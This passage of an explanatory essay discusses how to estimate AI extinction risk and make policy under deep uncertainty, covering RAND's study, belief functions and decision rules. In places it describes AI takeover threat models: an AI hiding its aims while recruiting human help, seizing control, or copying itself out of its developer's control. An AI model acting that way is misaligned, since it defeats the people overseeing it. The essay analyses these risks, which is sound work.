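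The compilers found these defeaters by reviewing the earlier case and questioning each claim as they wrote it, so someone with a different threat model might produce a different list. An open defeater shows where the argument still depends on trust, which a single probability would have hidden, but it doesn't prove that the system is dangerous.

### Could AI kill everyone if it tried?

In 2025 three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, examined whether AI could cause human extinction, without estimating the probability. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team doubted probability forecasts were much use for policy. They instead hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it.

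The analysts asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, so they could reason from physical limits instead of guessing at motives. For example, a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 survivors, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover.

The team considered three threats and reached a different verdict on each:

- Nuclear war: they found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction. Even if every warhead exploded, some people would probably survive.
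- Engineered disease: they could not rule it out. The main obstacle is that isolated communities would survive the first outbreak, so the AI would have to find and kill them by other means.
- Deliberate heating of the planet: very powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although the team was unsure what part AI would play.

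Vermeer's team concluded from these scenarios that an AI could cause human extinction only if it met four conditions. It would have to aim at extinction, gain control of the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after the people who maintain it had died.

This is the second step of the stepwise method, and it gives governments something to watch for. They don't have to agree on a probability to ask whether AI systems are gaining control of chemical plants, or whether robots could keep a power station running. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone will build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. He opposes halting AI development, but he recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, limiting the most powerful greenhouse gases, and improving surveillance for pandemics. These measures would help even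 if AI never becomes dangerous.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that a system far more intelligent than people would not be limited to the three methods RAND's researchers had thought of. Lists of scenarios usually have this weakness. A commenter replied that even a very capable AI would have a limited set of tools, and that critics should describe a method RAND had missed. The request is reasonable, but if critics could not describe one, that would be only weak evidence that none exists.

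A stronger objection is that an AI could take control without killing many people. The group points out that the Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam, which killed 1,150 people out of 9 million, or about 0.01%. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction slowly and by any means. The comparison leaves out the German army, which had already invaded, so the deaths alone do not measure the force involved. But it shows that RAND's four requirements belong to one threat model, in which the AI attacks while people can still resist. If people had already lost control, the AI would not need to hide and would have plenty of time to replace its human maintainers.

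Another commenter correctly answered that RAND had deliberately limited the study to extinction. This limit made the question precise enough to investigate, but it also means that the findings have little bearing on a permanent loss of control that leaves most people alive.

RAND's approach still includes judgements of likelihood, but expresses them in words such as "plausible" and "cannot rule out", which are less exact than probabilities. Its advantage is that readers can check the team's conclusions against facts about warheads, diseases and gases.

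### The pull of a vivid story

Thinking through a scenario in detail can make it seem more likely, because a detailed story is easier to imagine than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less likely.

Suppose an analyst gives a 10% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will cause a week-long national power failure in the next twenty years. To make the danger concrete, the analyst describes an attack by a hostile state (60% likely, given that such a failure happens), through a software supplier (50%), in the middle of winter (25%). The chance that all of this happens is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.75%. A reader who can picture this attack may still think the risk is well above 10%, much like the people in Tversky and Kahneman's flood experiment.

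Stories have limited influence on estimates, at least among people who are used to making forecasts. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration barely changed their estimates after weeks of hearing the concerned group's arguments. A newspaper reader may be much more easily swayed by a single frightening scenario.

Some details should change the estimate of the outcome. If the analyst had forgotten that engineers can often restart a power grid within hours, adding that step should lower the 10%. The winter setting shouldn't change the estimate, because a failure in summer would count just as much. An analyst can therefore ask whether the harm could happen without each detail in a scenario. If it could, the detail makes the scenario less likely but leaves the estimate of the harm unchanged.

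A story can also be a good reason to raise an estimate. Someone might put the chance of a long power failure at 0.1% because they can't think of any way it could happen. If they then accept that the winter story has a 0.75% chance, they must raise their overall estimate to at least 0.75%, because the story is one way for the failure to happen. RAND's work on greenhouse gases could similarly raise the estimate of a reader who had assumed that extinction was physically impossible.

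By the same arithmetic, refuting one scenario can leave most of the estimated risk in place. If someone shows that the winter attack could never work, the analyst's estimate of a long power failure should fall only from 10% to about 9.3%, because most of the risk came from other routes. Similarly, refuting one well-known account of AI catastrophe is only a modest reason for reassurance unless that account made up most of the risk.

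Analysts can guard against a wrong scenario by leaving out details that they have no evidence for. Murray and colleagues did this for the most capable attackers, whose methods are often unknown. To avoid "speculative details", they estimated the chance that such an attacker gets into a network but did not specify how. But an expert then has to average over many possible methods at once, which is hard.

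Analysts can also guard against a persuasive story by writing an equally detailed one in which the attack fails. In the power example, a supplier might notice the intrusion in autumn and warn the grid operators, who disconnect the affected machines before winter. If this version seems just as convincing, the analyst has learned that the first was persuasive because of its detail. The same precautions can still make sense in both stories. Spare equipment and a practised plan for restarting the grid would shorten a power failure in any season, whether the cause was a hostile state, a criminal or a storm.

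## How can decisions be made without an agreed probability?

A government can buy spare grid equipment without knowing what will cause the next power failure. Many measures against AI risk are harder to judge, because they are expensive and justified only if the risk is high enough. Officials have to decide on them while experts' estimates of it differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Some researchers want experts to report more than a probability, so that officials can see how much evidence supports it. Others look for decisions that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

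### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) uses a die with three unseen sides to argue that a single probability mixes up several questions. The player has seen one side with a star and two blank sides. If the question is how strongly the evidence supports a star, the answer is 1/6, because only one side is known to have one. If the question is whether a star could come up, the answer is 4/6, because only two sides are known to be blank. If asked how likely a star is, the player might say 1/3, since one of the three visible sides has one.

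In evidence theory, also known as Dempster–Shafer theory, the first answer is called Belief and the second Plausibility. Belief is the weight of evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is 1 minus the weight of evidence against it. The gap between them, here 3/6, is ignorance.

Lohn suggests that experts on AI risk give three numbers that add up to 1: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), their certainty that it won't (N), and their ignorance (I). For the die, [C, N, I] is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I.

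Evidence for a claim and evidence against it need not add up to 1. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. That gives 80% Belief in his guilt, but the other 20% is not evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness might still have named the right man. The triplet is therefore [0.8, 0, 0.2], with 0.8 for guilt, 0 for innocence and 0.2 assigned to neither.

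An expert who gives a 25% probability of catastrophe could therefore mean quite different things. With the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0], the expert has strong evidence that catastrophe won't happen and claims no ignorance. With [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the expert has almost no evidence either way, and the Plausibility of catastrophe is 99.7%. Lohn gets 25% from both triplets by dividing C by C + N.

He applies this to the 2023 collaboration between sceptics and concerned experts, whose starting estimates of 0.1% and 25% were 250 times apart. The two groups could in principle have had the same Belief:

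| Group | Belief (C) | Certainty against (N) | Ignorance (I) | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

With these numbers, the groups would agree on the case for catastrophe but not on the case against it. Lohn doubts that this describes their actual views, because they argued from different worldviews and each probably thought it had evidence the other lacked. But nobody asked them to rate the evidence for and against separately. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

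### Combining two experts

Evidence theory also has rules for combining what several experts say. Lohn imagines that expert A is 15% certain of catastrophe and expert B is 20% certain. An analyst first has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. Suppose they mean certainty that there will be no catastrophe. The analyst then multiplies each part of A's view by each part of B's:

| | B: catastrophe (0.2) | B: no catastrophe (0.8) |
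|---|---|---|
| A: catastrophe (0.15) | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| A: no catastrophe (0.85) | 0.17 | 0.68 |

The experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.68. The other two products add up to 0.29 and represent conflict, because a catastrophe can't both happen and not happen.

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest to total 1. Belief in catastrophe is then 0.03 / 0.71, or 0.042. No ignorance is left, so Plausibility is also 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance instead, which gives the triplet [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Belief is then 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.32.

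Dempster's rule can combine expert estimates of 15% and 20% into a figure of 4% because it treats the experts as independent sources and takes 50% as the neutral point. Both estimates are well below 50%, so each counts as evidence against catastrophe, and the two together are stronger evidence than either alone. In odds, A's 3 to 17 multiplied by B's 1 to 4 gives 3 to 68, which is 4.2%. Two independent medical tests that each make a disease unlikely combine in the same way.

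The result depends heavily on that neutral point. Suppose both experts had started at 1%, and each had then found separate evidence for catastrophe that raised A's estimate to 15% and B's to 20%. Bayes' rule would then combine the same two figures into about 81%.

The combined Belief also depends on the analyst's other choices. If the analyst treats the 85% and 80% as ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, and the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%. Lohn also considers an analyst who trusts each expert only 30% and counts the remaining 70% as ignorance.

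| Assumption about the experts | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Remainder is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Remainder is ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Each expert is 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

All of these rows assume that the experts are independent, which is doubtful for AI, where specialists read the same papers and argue with one another. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a kind of average that multiplies the estimates and takes a root. It combines estimates of 15% and 20% into about 17%, four times the figure from Dempster's rule.

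### Problems with the method

Lohn accepts that having several rules for combining evidence, with "strange and varied outcomes", is an important shortcoming. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave a famous example. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. Dempster's rule discards every combination in which they disagree, so it makes the tumour certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule would leave the diagnosis almost entirely unknown, which seems closer to the truth.

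In *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990), the computer scientist Judea Pearl makes a deeper objection. He argues that Belief measures the chance that the evidence proves a claim, whereas someone who has to act usually wants the chance that the claim is true. In his example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, Peter will guess which by tossing a coin, and Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul's chance of winning is 50%. But while the filling is unknown, neither result of the toss would prove that Paul wins, so his Belief in winning is zero. Learning that the sandwich is ham would raise his Belief to 50%, and so would learning that it is turkey. Someone who relied on Belief might therefore pay to find out the filling, even though the answer could not change the chance of winning.

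Updating with Dempster's rule can also hide ignorance. In another of Pearl's examples, one of three prisoners is guilty, each equally likely to be, and a jailer names the second as innocent. If the third is guilty, the jailer had to name the second. If the first is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how he would choose. The first prisoner's probability of guilt could therefore be anything from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2 for both Belief and Plausibility, so the result doesn't show this uncertainty.

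Lohn quotes Pearl's praise for belief functions as "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". In the next sentence, Pearl adds that the methods for combining evidence can't use this richness. A published reply, *The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions*, accepts Pearl's argument given its assumptions but questions whether they are always necessary.

Lohn turns a triplet into a probability by dividing C by C + N, but this ignores I. In the die example, one visible side has a star, two visible sides don't, and three sides are unseen. Lohn's method gives a 33% chance of a star because it assumes that stars are as common on the unseen sides as on the visible ones. If each unseen side is instead equally likely to have a star or not, the chance is 1/6 + 1/2 × 3/6, or about 42%. Neither assumption is clearly right, though the difference is small for a die.

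The way ignorance is divided matters much more when ignorance is high. The concerned expert's [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] gives 25% by Lohn's formula, but swapping the first two numbers gives 75%, although the evidence has barely changed. Splitting the ignorance evenly gives about 50% in both cases. The comparison between the sceptics and the concerned group depends just as much on this choice. With an even split, the triplets in the first table become probabilities of about 25% and 50%, so the groups differ by only a factor of two.

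These objections weaken Lohn's arithmetic more than his two extra questions. It is useful for an official to know that an expert's 25% comes from near-total ignorance, whichever formula connects the number to the ignorance. Lohn says that the aim is to think and communicate more clearly about risk, and that experts asked for Belief and Plausibility are still trying to "quantify the unknowable".

### Ranges and confidence ratings

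A simpler way to express doubt is to give a range of probabilities. In spring 2011, President Obama's advisers disagreed about whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Their estimates ranged from 30% or 40% to 95%. Obama complained that the discussion gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and treated the odds as about even.

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that anyone who has to choose between actions can reduce a range of probability estimates to a single figure. They imagine two urns, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%. Someone who can't tell the urns apart has a 60% chance of drawing a red marble. Likewise, a decision maker who finds estimates of 40% and 80% equally believable should act on 60%.

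Giving decision makers a range of estimates works if they can say how believable each estimate is. The 2023 collaboration ended with two estimates, 0.12% from the sceptics and 20% from the other group. Weighting them equally gives an average of about 10%, while someone who thinks the sceptics are nine times as likely to be right gets about 2%. The disagreement about AI risk is largely a disagreement about those weights, so giving decision makers a range leaves the hardest part, choosing the weights, to them.

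Many people also treat vague odds as worse odds. The economist Daniel Ellsberg compared an urn that was half red and half black with one whose mix was unknown. People often pay to bet on the known urn rather than the unknown one, whichever colour wins. If the odds were their reason, they would have to think red and black each had less than an even chance in the unknown urn, which is impossible. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this a mistake. On their view, vagueness by itself is no reason to raise or lower an estimate of AI risk.

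They prefer to give a single probability and describe confidence separately. In a later paper, *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, they distinguish three things that an adviser might mean by "low confidence":

- The evidence is unreliable, so the estimate depends mostly on what the adviser believed beforehand.
- Reasonable people disagree widely about the right estimate.
- New information could soon change the estimate.

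The chance of improving an estimate with new information matters most when deciding whether to wait. In 2007 American analysts were virtually certain that a site at al-Kibar in Syria was a military reactor. But they had found no other parts of a weapons programme, so the head of the CIA told President Bush that he had low confidence that one existed. The reactor was years away from producing material for a bomb, and there was more to learn, so Bush decided not to attack. The evidence for bin Laden's location was weaker. But by spring 2011 the CIA had run out of good ways to improve it, and bin Laden might leave at any time, so Obama ordered the raid.

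Friedman and Zeckhauser tested the distinction on 223 American and foreign national security professionals and found that each kind of confidence had its own effect on how the participants judged a proposed decision. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change asks its scientists to rate the evidence and the agreement among experts separately, and reports on AI risk could also give separate ratings for each.

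Narayanan and Kapoor cite this work in AI as Normal Technology and argue that forecasts of AI extinction are weak on both evidence and agreement. They also doubt that new evidence could change people's estimates of the risk much. How much it can change them probably depends on the question. A few months of testing in 2026 greatly changed what was known about AI and computer networks. But even the best cruxes from the 2023 collaboration were expected to close little of the gap between sceptics and concerned experts by 2030, so a government that waited for the two groups to agree could delay its decisions for a very long time.

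### When the disagreement matters

Officials don't always need a precise probability. They need to know whether it is high enough to justify what they are considering. Suppose a measure costs c and removes a share r of the risk of a loss L. If the probability of the loss is p, the measure prevents an expected loss of r × p × L. It is worth its cost if

p > c / (r × L).

Suppose a measure costs 1 and cuts the risk of losing 1,000 by a tenth. It is worth its cost if the risk is above 1 / (0.1 × 1,000), or 1%. Two experts who put the risk at 5% and 20% would value the measure at 5 and 20, both well above its cost, so their dispute doesn't affect this decision. The sceptics and concerned experts of 2023, at 0.12% and 20%, would value it at 0.12 and 20, so the decision depends on which group is right.

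The same people may agree about one policy but not another. The table shows when a measure that cuts the risk by a tenth is worth its cost.

| Cost | Threshold | Risk of 0.12% | Risk of 5% | Risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | 10% | No | No | Yes |

Even the sceptics would pay for the cheapest measure, so an official could start with measures that everyone would support and ask for better estimates only where they would change the decision.

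The threshold is no more reliable than the estimates used to calculate it. If the measure removes a hundredth of the risk instead of a tenth, the threshold rises from 1% to 10%. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that policymakers need to know what a proposed measure would change, which they can't learn from P(doom). Two officials could agree that the risk is 5% and still disagree about a safety rule, because one expects companies to evade it.

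People can also misjudge a probability when they have no threshold to compare it with. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI because her P(doom) was only 15%. With the figures above, a 15% risk would justify spending up to 15 on a measure that cut that risk by a tenth.

### Averages, worst cases and regret

The official can use a threshold only if there is a probability to compare with it. When that probability depends on which model of the danger is right, the official can take a weighted average of the models' estimates or use a rule that needs no weights. Manski's *Policy in an Uncertain World* lists three common rules: maximising the expected result (which does need weights), making the worst result as good as possible, and keeping the largest regret as small as possible.

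Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000, and its probability is 0.1% under a mild model and 30% under a severe one. A government can do nothing, spend 5 on safeguards that halve the risk, or accept a pause in AI development that costs 80 and removes 90% of the risk. The table gives the cost of each option plus the remaining expected loss.

| Option | Mild model | Severe model | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
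| Nothing | 1 | 300 | 190 |
| Safeguards | 5.5 | 155 | 45 |
| Pause | 80.1 | 110 | 79.1 |

Calculating expected value requires a weight for each model. With these numbers, doing nothing is best if the severe model has less than about a 3% chance of being right, safeguards are best if it has between about 3% and 62%, and the pause is best above that. Two people can therefore choose the same policy even if one thinks the severe model is twenty times as likely to be right as the other does.

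The worst-case rule is to compare only the highest figure in each row and choose the option where it is lowest, which is the pause, at 110. The result is the same whether the severe model has a 60% chance of being right or a one-in-a-million chance. This makes the rule attractive to someone who distrusts every probability, but it also means that the decision depends on the most pessimistic model on the list.

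The rule is also sensitive to which other models are on the list. Suppose somebody adds a third model, like the severe one except that a pause hands the lead to a careless competitor and raises the risk to 40%. The worst result of a pause is now 480, so under the rule, safeguards become the better choice. In an expected-value calculation, the new model would change the results only in proportion to its weight.

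Regret is the difference between an option's result and the best result available under the same model. Doing nothing is the best option in the mild model, where a pause is 79.1 worse, but in the severe model doing nothing is 190 worse than a pause. The regret from safeguards is never more than 45, so someone who wants to minimise the largest regret would choose them. This rule suits an official who will have to answer for the decision later, but it too ignores how likely each model is.

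### Testing policies against many futures

RAND uses the term "deep uncertainty" for problems in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how actions, consequences and probabilities are related. It applies a method called robust decision making to such problems in areas such as water supply, energy and coastal protection. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the method's aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. Analysts begin with several candidate policies instead of predicting the future and choosing the best policy for it. They use a computer to test each policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, look for the conditions in which it does badly, change it to cope with them, and test it again.

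Such a search might find two ways the safeguards that cost 5 could fail. They are worth their cost when the risk multiplied by the share they remove is above 0.5%. They fail if they halve a risk that was under 1%, or if the risk is 20% but they remove less than 2.5% of it. In the first case, the government can only accept the small waste. In the second, it could improve the policy by testing whether the safeguards work and preparing stricter limits in case they don't.

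*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies this approach to AI. Plans that depend on an agreed forecast tend either to stall while people argue about the assumptions or to fail when the forecast turns out wrong. But people who disagree about probabilities can still tell one another what they would do in a given scenario. Mengesha therefore proposes a public registry of scenarios, in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside.

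In one of Mengesha's scenarios, a model copies itself out of its developer's control but can't improve itself. A sceptic who thinks this almost impossible should find it easy to promise a strong response, because they never expect to have to carry it out. This makes responses easier to agree on than probabilities, but promises made so easily may not be kept. Mengesha suggests that companies post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. Companies may resist, because vague commitments leave them freer to compete. Badly chosen triggers would also cause false alarms or miss real danger.

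Robust decision making still requires judgement about what is likely. If an analyst generates 900 mild futures and 100 dangerous ones, doing nothing may succeed in 90% of them, but that percentage reflects how the analyst chose the futures. The futures may also all come from one computer model, in which case any threat that the model's structure omits will be missing from all 1,000.

A policy can be robust to one kind of uncertainty but not another. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course advanced AI takes, by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI weapons. The strategy deliberately does not try to slow AI down. It could work well whether progress is fast or slow and whichever country leads, but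 it would presumably help much less if the main danger were that a country lost control of its own systems.

### Policies that help even if the risk is negligible

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should put no weight on estimates of the probability that AI causes extinction, but they still recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". They call this approach resilience in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. A summary of their essay, Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), lists four kinds of resilience: protecting democratic institutions, building the skills and rules that defences need, measures that help whatever course AI takes, and measures that assume people will remain in control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to fund research that reduces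 the uncertainty.

They oppose restrictions on AI development, partly on principle. In a liberal democracy, they argue, the state should not limit people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for example, would burden the people and companies that use them, and a government could not justify it to them with a probability that nobody can explain. They also expect such restrictions to increase the risk. Their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, calls efforts to stop dangerous AI from spreading "brittle" because they rely on a single point of control, whereas resilience spreads defences across society.

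One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse, either. The reader was willing to look for policies that help if the risk is negligible, but thought those policies should also help if it is high.

The reply is right, as the invented figures for safeguards and a pause illustrate. If the risk is 0.1%, safeguards that cost 5 prevent an expected loss of only 0.5, so they would fail Narayanan and Kapoor's test unless they had other benefits, such as reducing ordinary cyberattacks. Most insurance would also fail, because a fire policy is a waste of money for someone whose house can't burn. An AI policy that passes the test might still leave most of the risk in place if the severe model is right.

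Narayanan and Kapoor say that they describe the median outcome, the middle of the range they expect. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that people should ask what AI might do as well as what it will probably do. This matters for policy because the median outcome can be ordinary even when the chance of catastrophe is 20%. However, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about legitimacy doesn't depend on the median. A government that imposes heavy burdens on people does owe them a reason, and the size of the possible loss can be part of that reason only if officials can explain why the loss might happen.

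### "Big bang, low bar"

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. People already accept this in emergency rooms, which examine many patients who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is much worse than a false alarm. Criminal courts make the opposite trade-off, letting some guilty people go free to avoid convicting innocent ones. In both cases, the burden of proof depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

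Price concludes that people who dismiss the danger from AI need a much stronger argument than people who want it taken seriously. He uses commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that might threaten the whole species. The comparison is loose, because flights are repeated events and people may develop superintelligence only once. But every median estimate in the expert surveys is thousands of times higher than that limit, so a more careful comparison would probably not change the conclusion.

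The usual objection is known as Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands a person's wallet and threatens to use magic to kill a quadrillion people if they refuse. Even if the threat has only a one in a trillion chance of being real, the expected loss is 1,000 lives, which seems a good reason to hand over the wallet. Anyone could justify almost any demand by making the threat large enough. Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar worry about counting all the future generations that extinction would prevent, because a large enough loss makes AI risk outrank everything else, however unlikely it is.

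Price accepts the objection in general but thinks it is irrelevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". This will not convince someone who rejects all of those estimates as guesswork. But the case for concern does not depend on tiny probabilities or trillions of hypothetical people. If a catastrophe killed everyone now alive, even the sceptics' 0.12% would mean an expected loss of nearly 10 million lives. To call the danger negligible in Price's sense, someone would have to be confident that the risk is thousands of times lower than that, and guesswork can't justify that confidence either.

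Price's principle sets a low bar for investigating a danger and preparing for it, which is fairly cheap. It doesn't by itself justify an expensive measure, which must also reduce the risk by enough to justify its cost. The principle applies to the measure's own dangers too. If a pause might hand the lead to a careless competitor, or strict controls might give one government permanent power over everyone else, the people proposing the measure have to take those large disasters seriously, even if they seem unlikely.

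## Why might a civil servant decline to give a number?

In a March 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Irving told Nathan Labenz that the AI companies' plan for loss of control would not get beyond "a couple of nines" of reliability. Labenz asked whether he could subtract one nine, or 90%, from 100% and conclude that Irving's P(doom) was at least 10%. Irving declined to answer, saying that he did not give numbers "as a civil servant".

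Labenz admitted that his own usual answer, 10% to 90%, was also a way of not answering. He then asked whether Irving took the possibility of catastrophe very seriously, and Irving said yes. Elsewhere in the interview, Irving also shared his general view but withheld numbers. He would not say exactly how soon he expected very advanced AI, or how close AI systems were to surviving on their own outside their developers' control, but he said AISI gave "significant credence" to fast progress.

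He gave no fuller reason, so the explanations below are only possibilities. Official documents and similar cases make some more plausible than others.

### Why the 10% doesn't follow

A limit of two nines implies a failure rate of at least 1%. The rate could be 10% or much higher, but the limit doesn't establish that.

The companies plan to use monitoring and ordinary safety measures to keep control until AI systems can help find better methods. Even an agreed failure rate for this plan would not be a P(doom), because the plan could fail in ways that people survive. For example, developers might discover that the better methods don't work and stop in time. Labenz recognized this difference and offered Irving the option of saying that things could go wrong without reaching the "doom category".

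If the plan has a 10% chance of failing and 30% of failures end in catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe from loss of control is 3%. But the plan doesn't cover deliberate misuse of AI. If misuse independently adds a 4% risk, the total is about 7%. Other assumptions would put the total well above 10%.

A reliability figure also needs a time period. If the plan is 99% reliable over the whole transition to superintelligence, the chance of failure is 1%. If it is 99% reliable each year, the chance of at least one failure in ten years is 9.6%. Irving didn't specify a period, so nobody can work out his P(doom) from what he said.

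### Speaking for the government

A listener might take a figure from AISI's chief scientist as the government's own estimate. British civil servants' contracts include a code whose core values are integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality (Civil Service Commission, *The Civil Service Code*). Under a separate management code, officials "must clear in advance" any material for publication or broadcast that draws on official information or experience, a rule Gould (2025) quoted in *Civil Servants*, an answer to a parliamentary question. Even if Irving had called a figure his personal opinion, it would still have drawn on his official experience.

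An older version of the ministers' code of conduct, reproduced by Discover Leveson, describes civil servants as giving evidence to parliamentary committees on ministers' behalf and under their direction. An official who offered a committee a personal P(doom) would be going beyond that role.

The rules on speaking in public became stricter in June 2025, when new internal guidance barred senior and mid-ranking officials from events with question-and-answer sessions or where organisers expected journalists (Markson, 2025, *New rules on officials speaking in public will have 'chilling effect'*). White and Thomas, of the Institute for Government think tank, agreed that ministers should be the government's main spokespeople but objected to making them the only ones. Former senior officials also protested. In October a minister clarified the rules and said it was important for civil servants to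 speak about matters they were responsible for (Markson, 2025, *Think tank welcomes 'relaxation' of rules on civil servants speaking in public*).

Irving's two-hour interview five months later shows that an expert official could still answer questions at length. None of these rules forbids stating a probability, but clearance is presumably easier to get for an existing position than for a new number. Irving said early in the interview that the things he could say were mostly AISI's official view as well, and AISI had published no P(doom) for him to repeat. This explanation is the best supported because it relies only on his own words and the rules he worked under.

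### A figure that someone has to justify

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in *AI as Normal Technology* suggests another reason. They oppose using forecasts of AI extinction in public policy, though they accept that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. They argue that a policymaker who acts on a forecast has to explain it to the public, and needs the forecaster to provide that explanation. By this standard, a researcher could reasonably say "50%" when an official with the same evidence could not.

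British officials had already had trouble with a number they had not properly explained. On 31 October 2020 Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, presented a chart of possible COVID-19 deaths in which one scenario reached about 4,000 a day. The government had not published the data and assumptions behind the chart, and the UK Statistics Authority publicly called for more transparency. Those scenarios came from models that other scientists could examine, whereas an official who gave a P(doom) could publish only the reasons for it, because there would be no calculation behind it.

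However, verbal judgements need justifying too. Irving gave no calculation for "significant credence" in fast progress, though the phrase could affect policy as much as "40%" would. The main difference is that the lack of a method is more obvious when the judgement is given as a number.

### Officials and advisers who did answer

Lina Khan was in office when she called her P(doom) of 15% optimistic. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, this bewildered experts. They would call someone optimistic only if their figure was about a thousand times lower. Khan's agency, the US Federal Trade Commission, dealt with competition and consumer protection, so few people would have mistaken her remark for an official threat assessment. A figure from Irving, whose job was to assess this threat, could more easily be mistaken for one.

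In a television interview in June 2023, Matt Clifford, an adviser to the British prime minister, was asked for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity. He said only that it was "not zero". But he also said that within two years AI could be powerful enough to help kill many people, though not everyone. Although he had refused to give a percentage, newspapers turned this into warnings that humanity had two years left to act, and Clifford complained that the headlines had lost the nuance.

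In April 2023, before he entered government, Paul Christiano published estimates of a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He defined each outcome and warned readers not to treat the numbers as precise. When the US government put him in charge of AI safety at its own institute a year later, Ars Technica called him an "AI doomer" in a headline. Irving had worked closely with Christiano at OpenAI and presumably knew about this.

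These cases suggest that an official has good reason to worry about headlines. Khan and Christiano both kept their jobs, though, so the cases don't show that the figures did lasting harm.

### Secret evidence and sceptical colleagues

AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, according to The New York Times. Irving was cautious even about everyday crime. When Labenz asked why criminals were not already causing more chaos with AI, Irving said he didn't know what his national security partners would want him to say.

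A published probability can reveal secret evidence if it changes. Suppose an official says 10% in March and 20% in April, after a secret test. The odds of catastrophe have risen from 1:9 to 1:4, so anyone who trusts the official can infer that the new evidence was 2.25 times as likely if a catastrophe was coming as if it was not. But a single round number reveals very little, and Britain publishes a terrorism threat level that relies on secret intelligence, with "severe" meaning that an attack is highly likely. Secrecy is therefore a better explanation for why Irving would not describe AISI's scenarios in detail than for why he would not give a figure.

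Irving may also have wanted to keep the trust of people who doubted the danger. He told Labenz that national security officials usually accepted that AI risks existed, but had many other risks "on fire right now". He said AISI looked for common ground and built evidence gradually. In *Reflections on AISI*, written as he prepared to leave, he says that AI developers agree on the details of biological misuse, so AISI can concentrate on breaking their safeguards, but that people still disagree widely about whether loss of control is plausible at all.

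A sceptical official might accept AISI's finding that a model can break into a company's network, but distrust the institute after hearing Irving, its chief scientist, give a high chance of extinction. No public document shows that this worried him, but it would be a sensible concern for someone whose institute had no regulatory power and relied on persuading others. However, withholding an estimate also prevents sceptics from challenging it.

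### The government does quantify other risks

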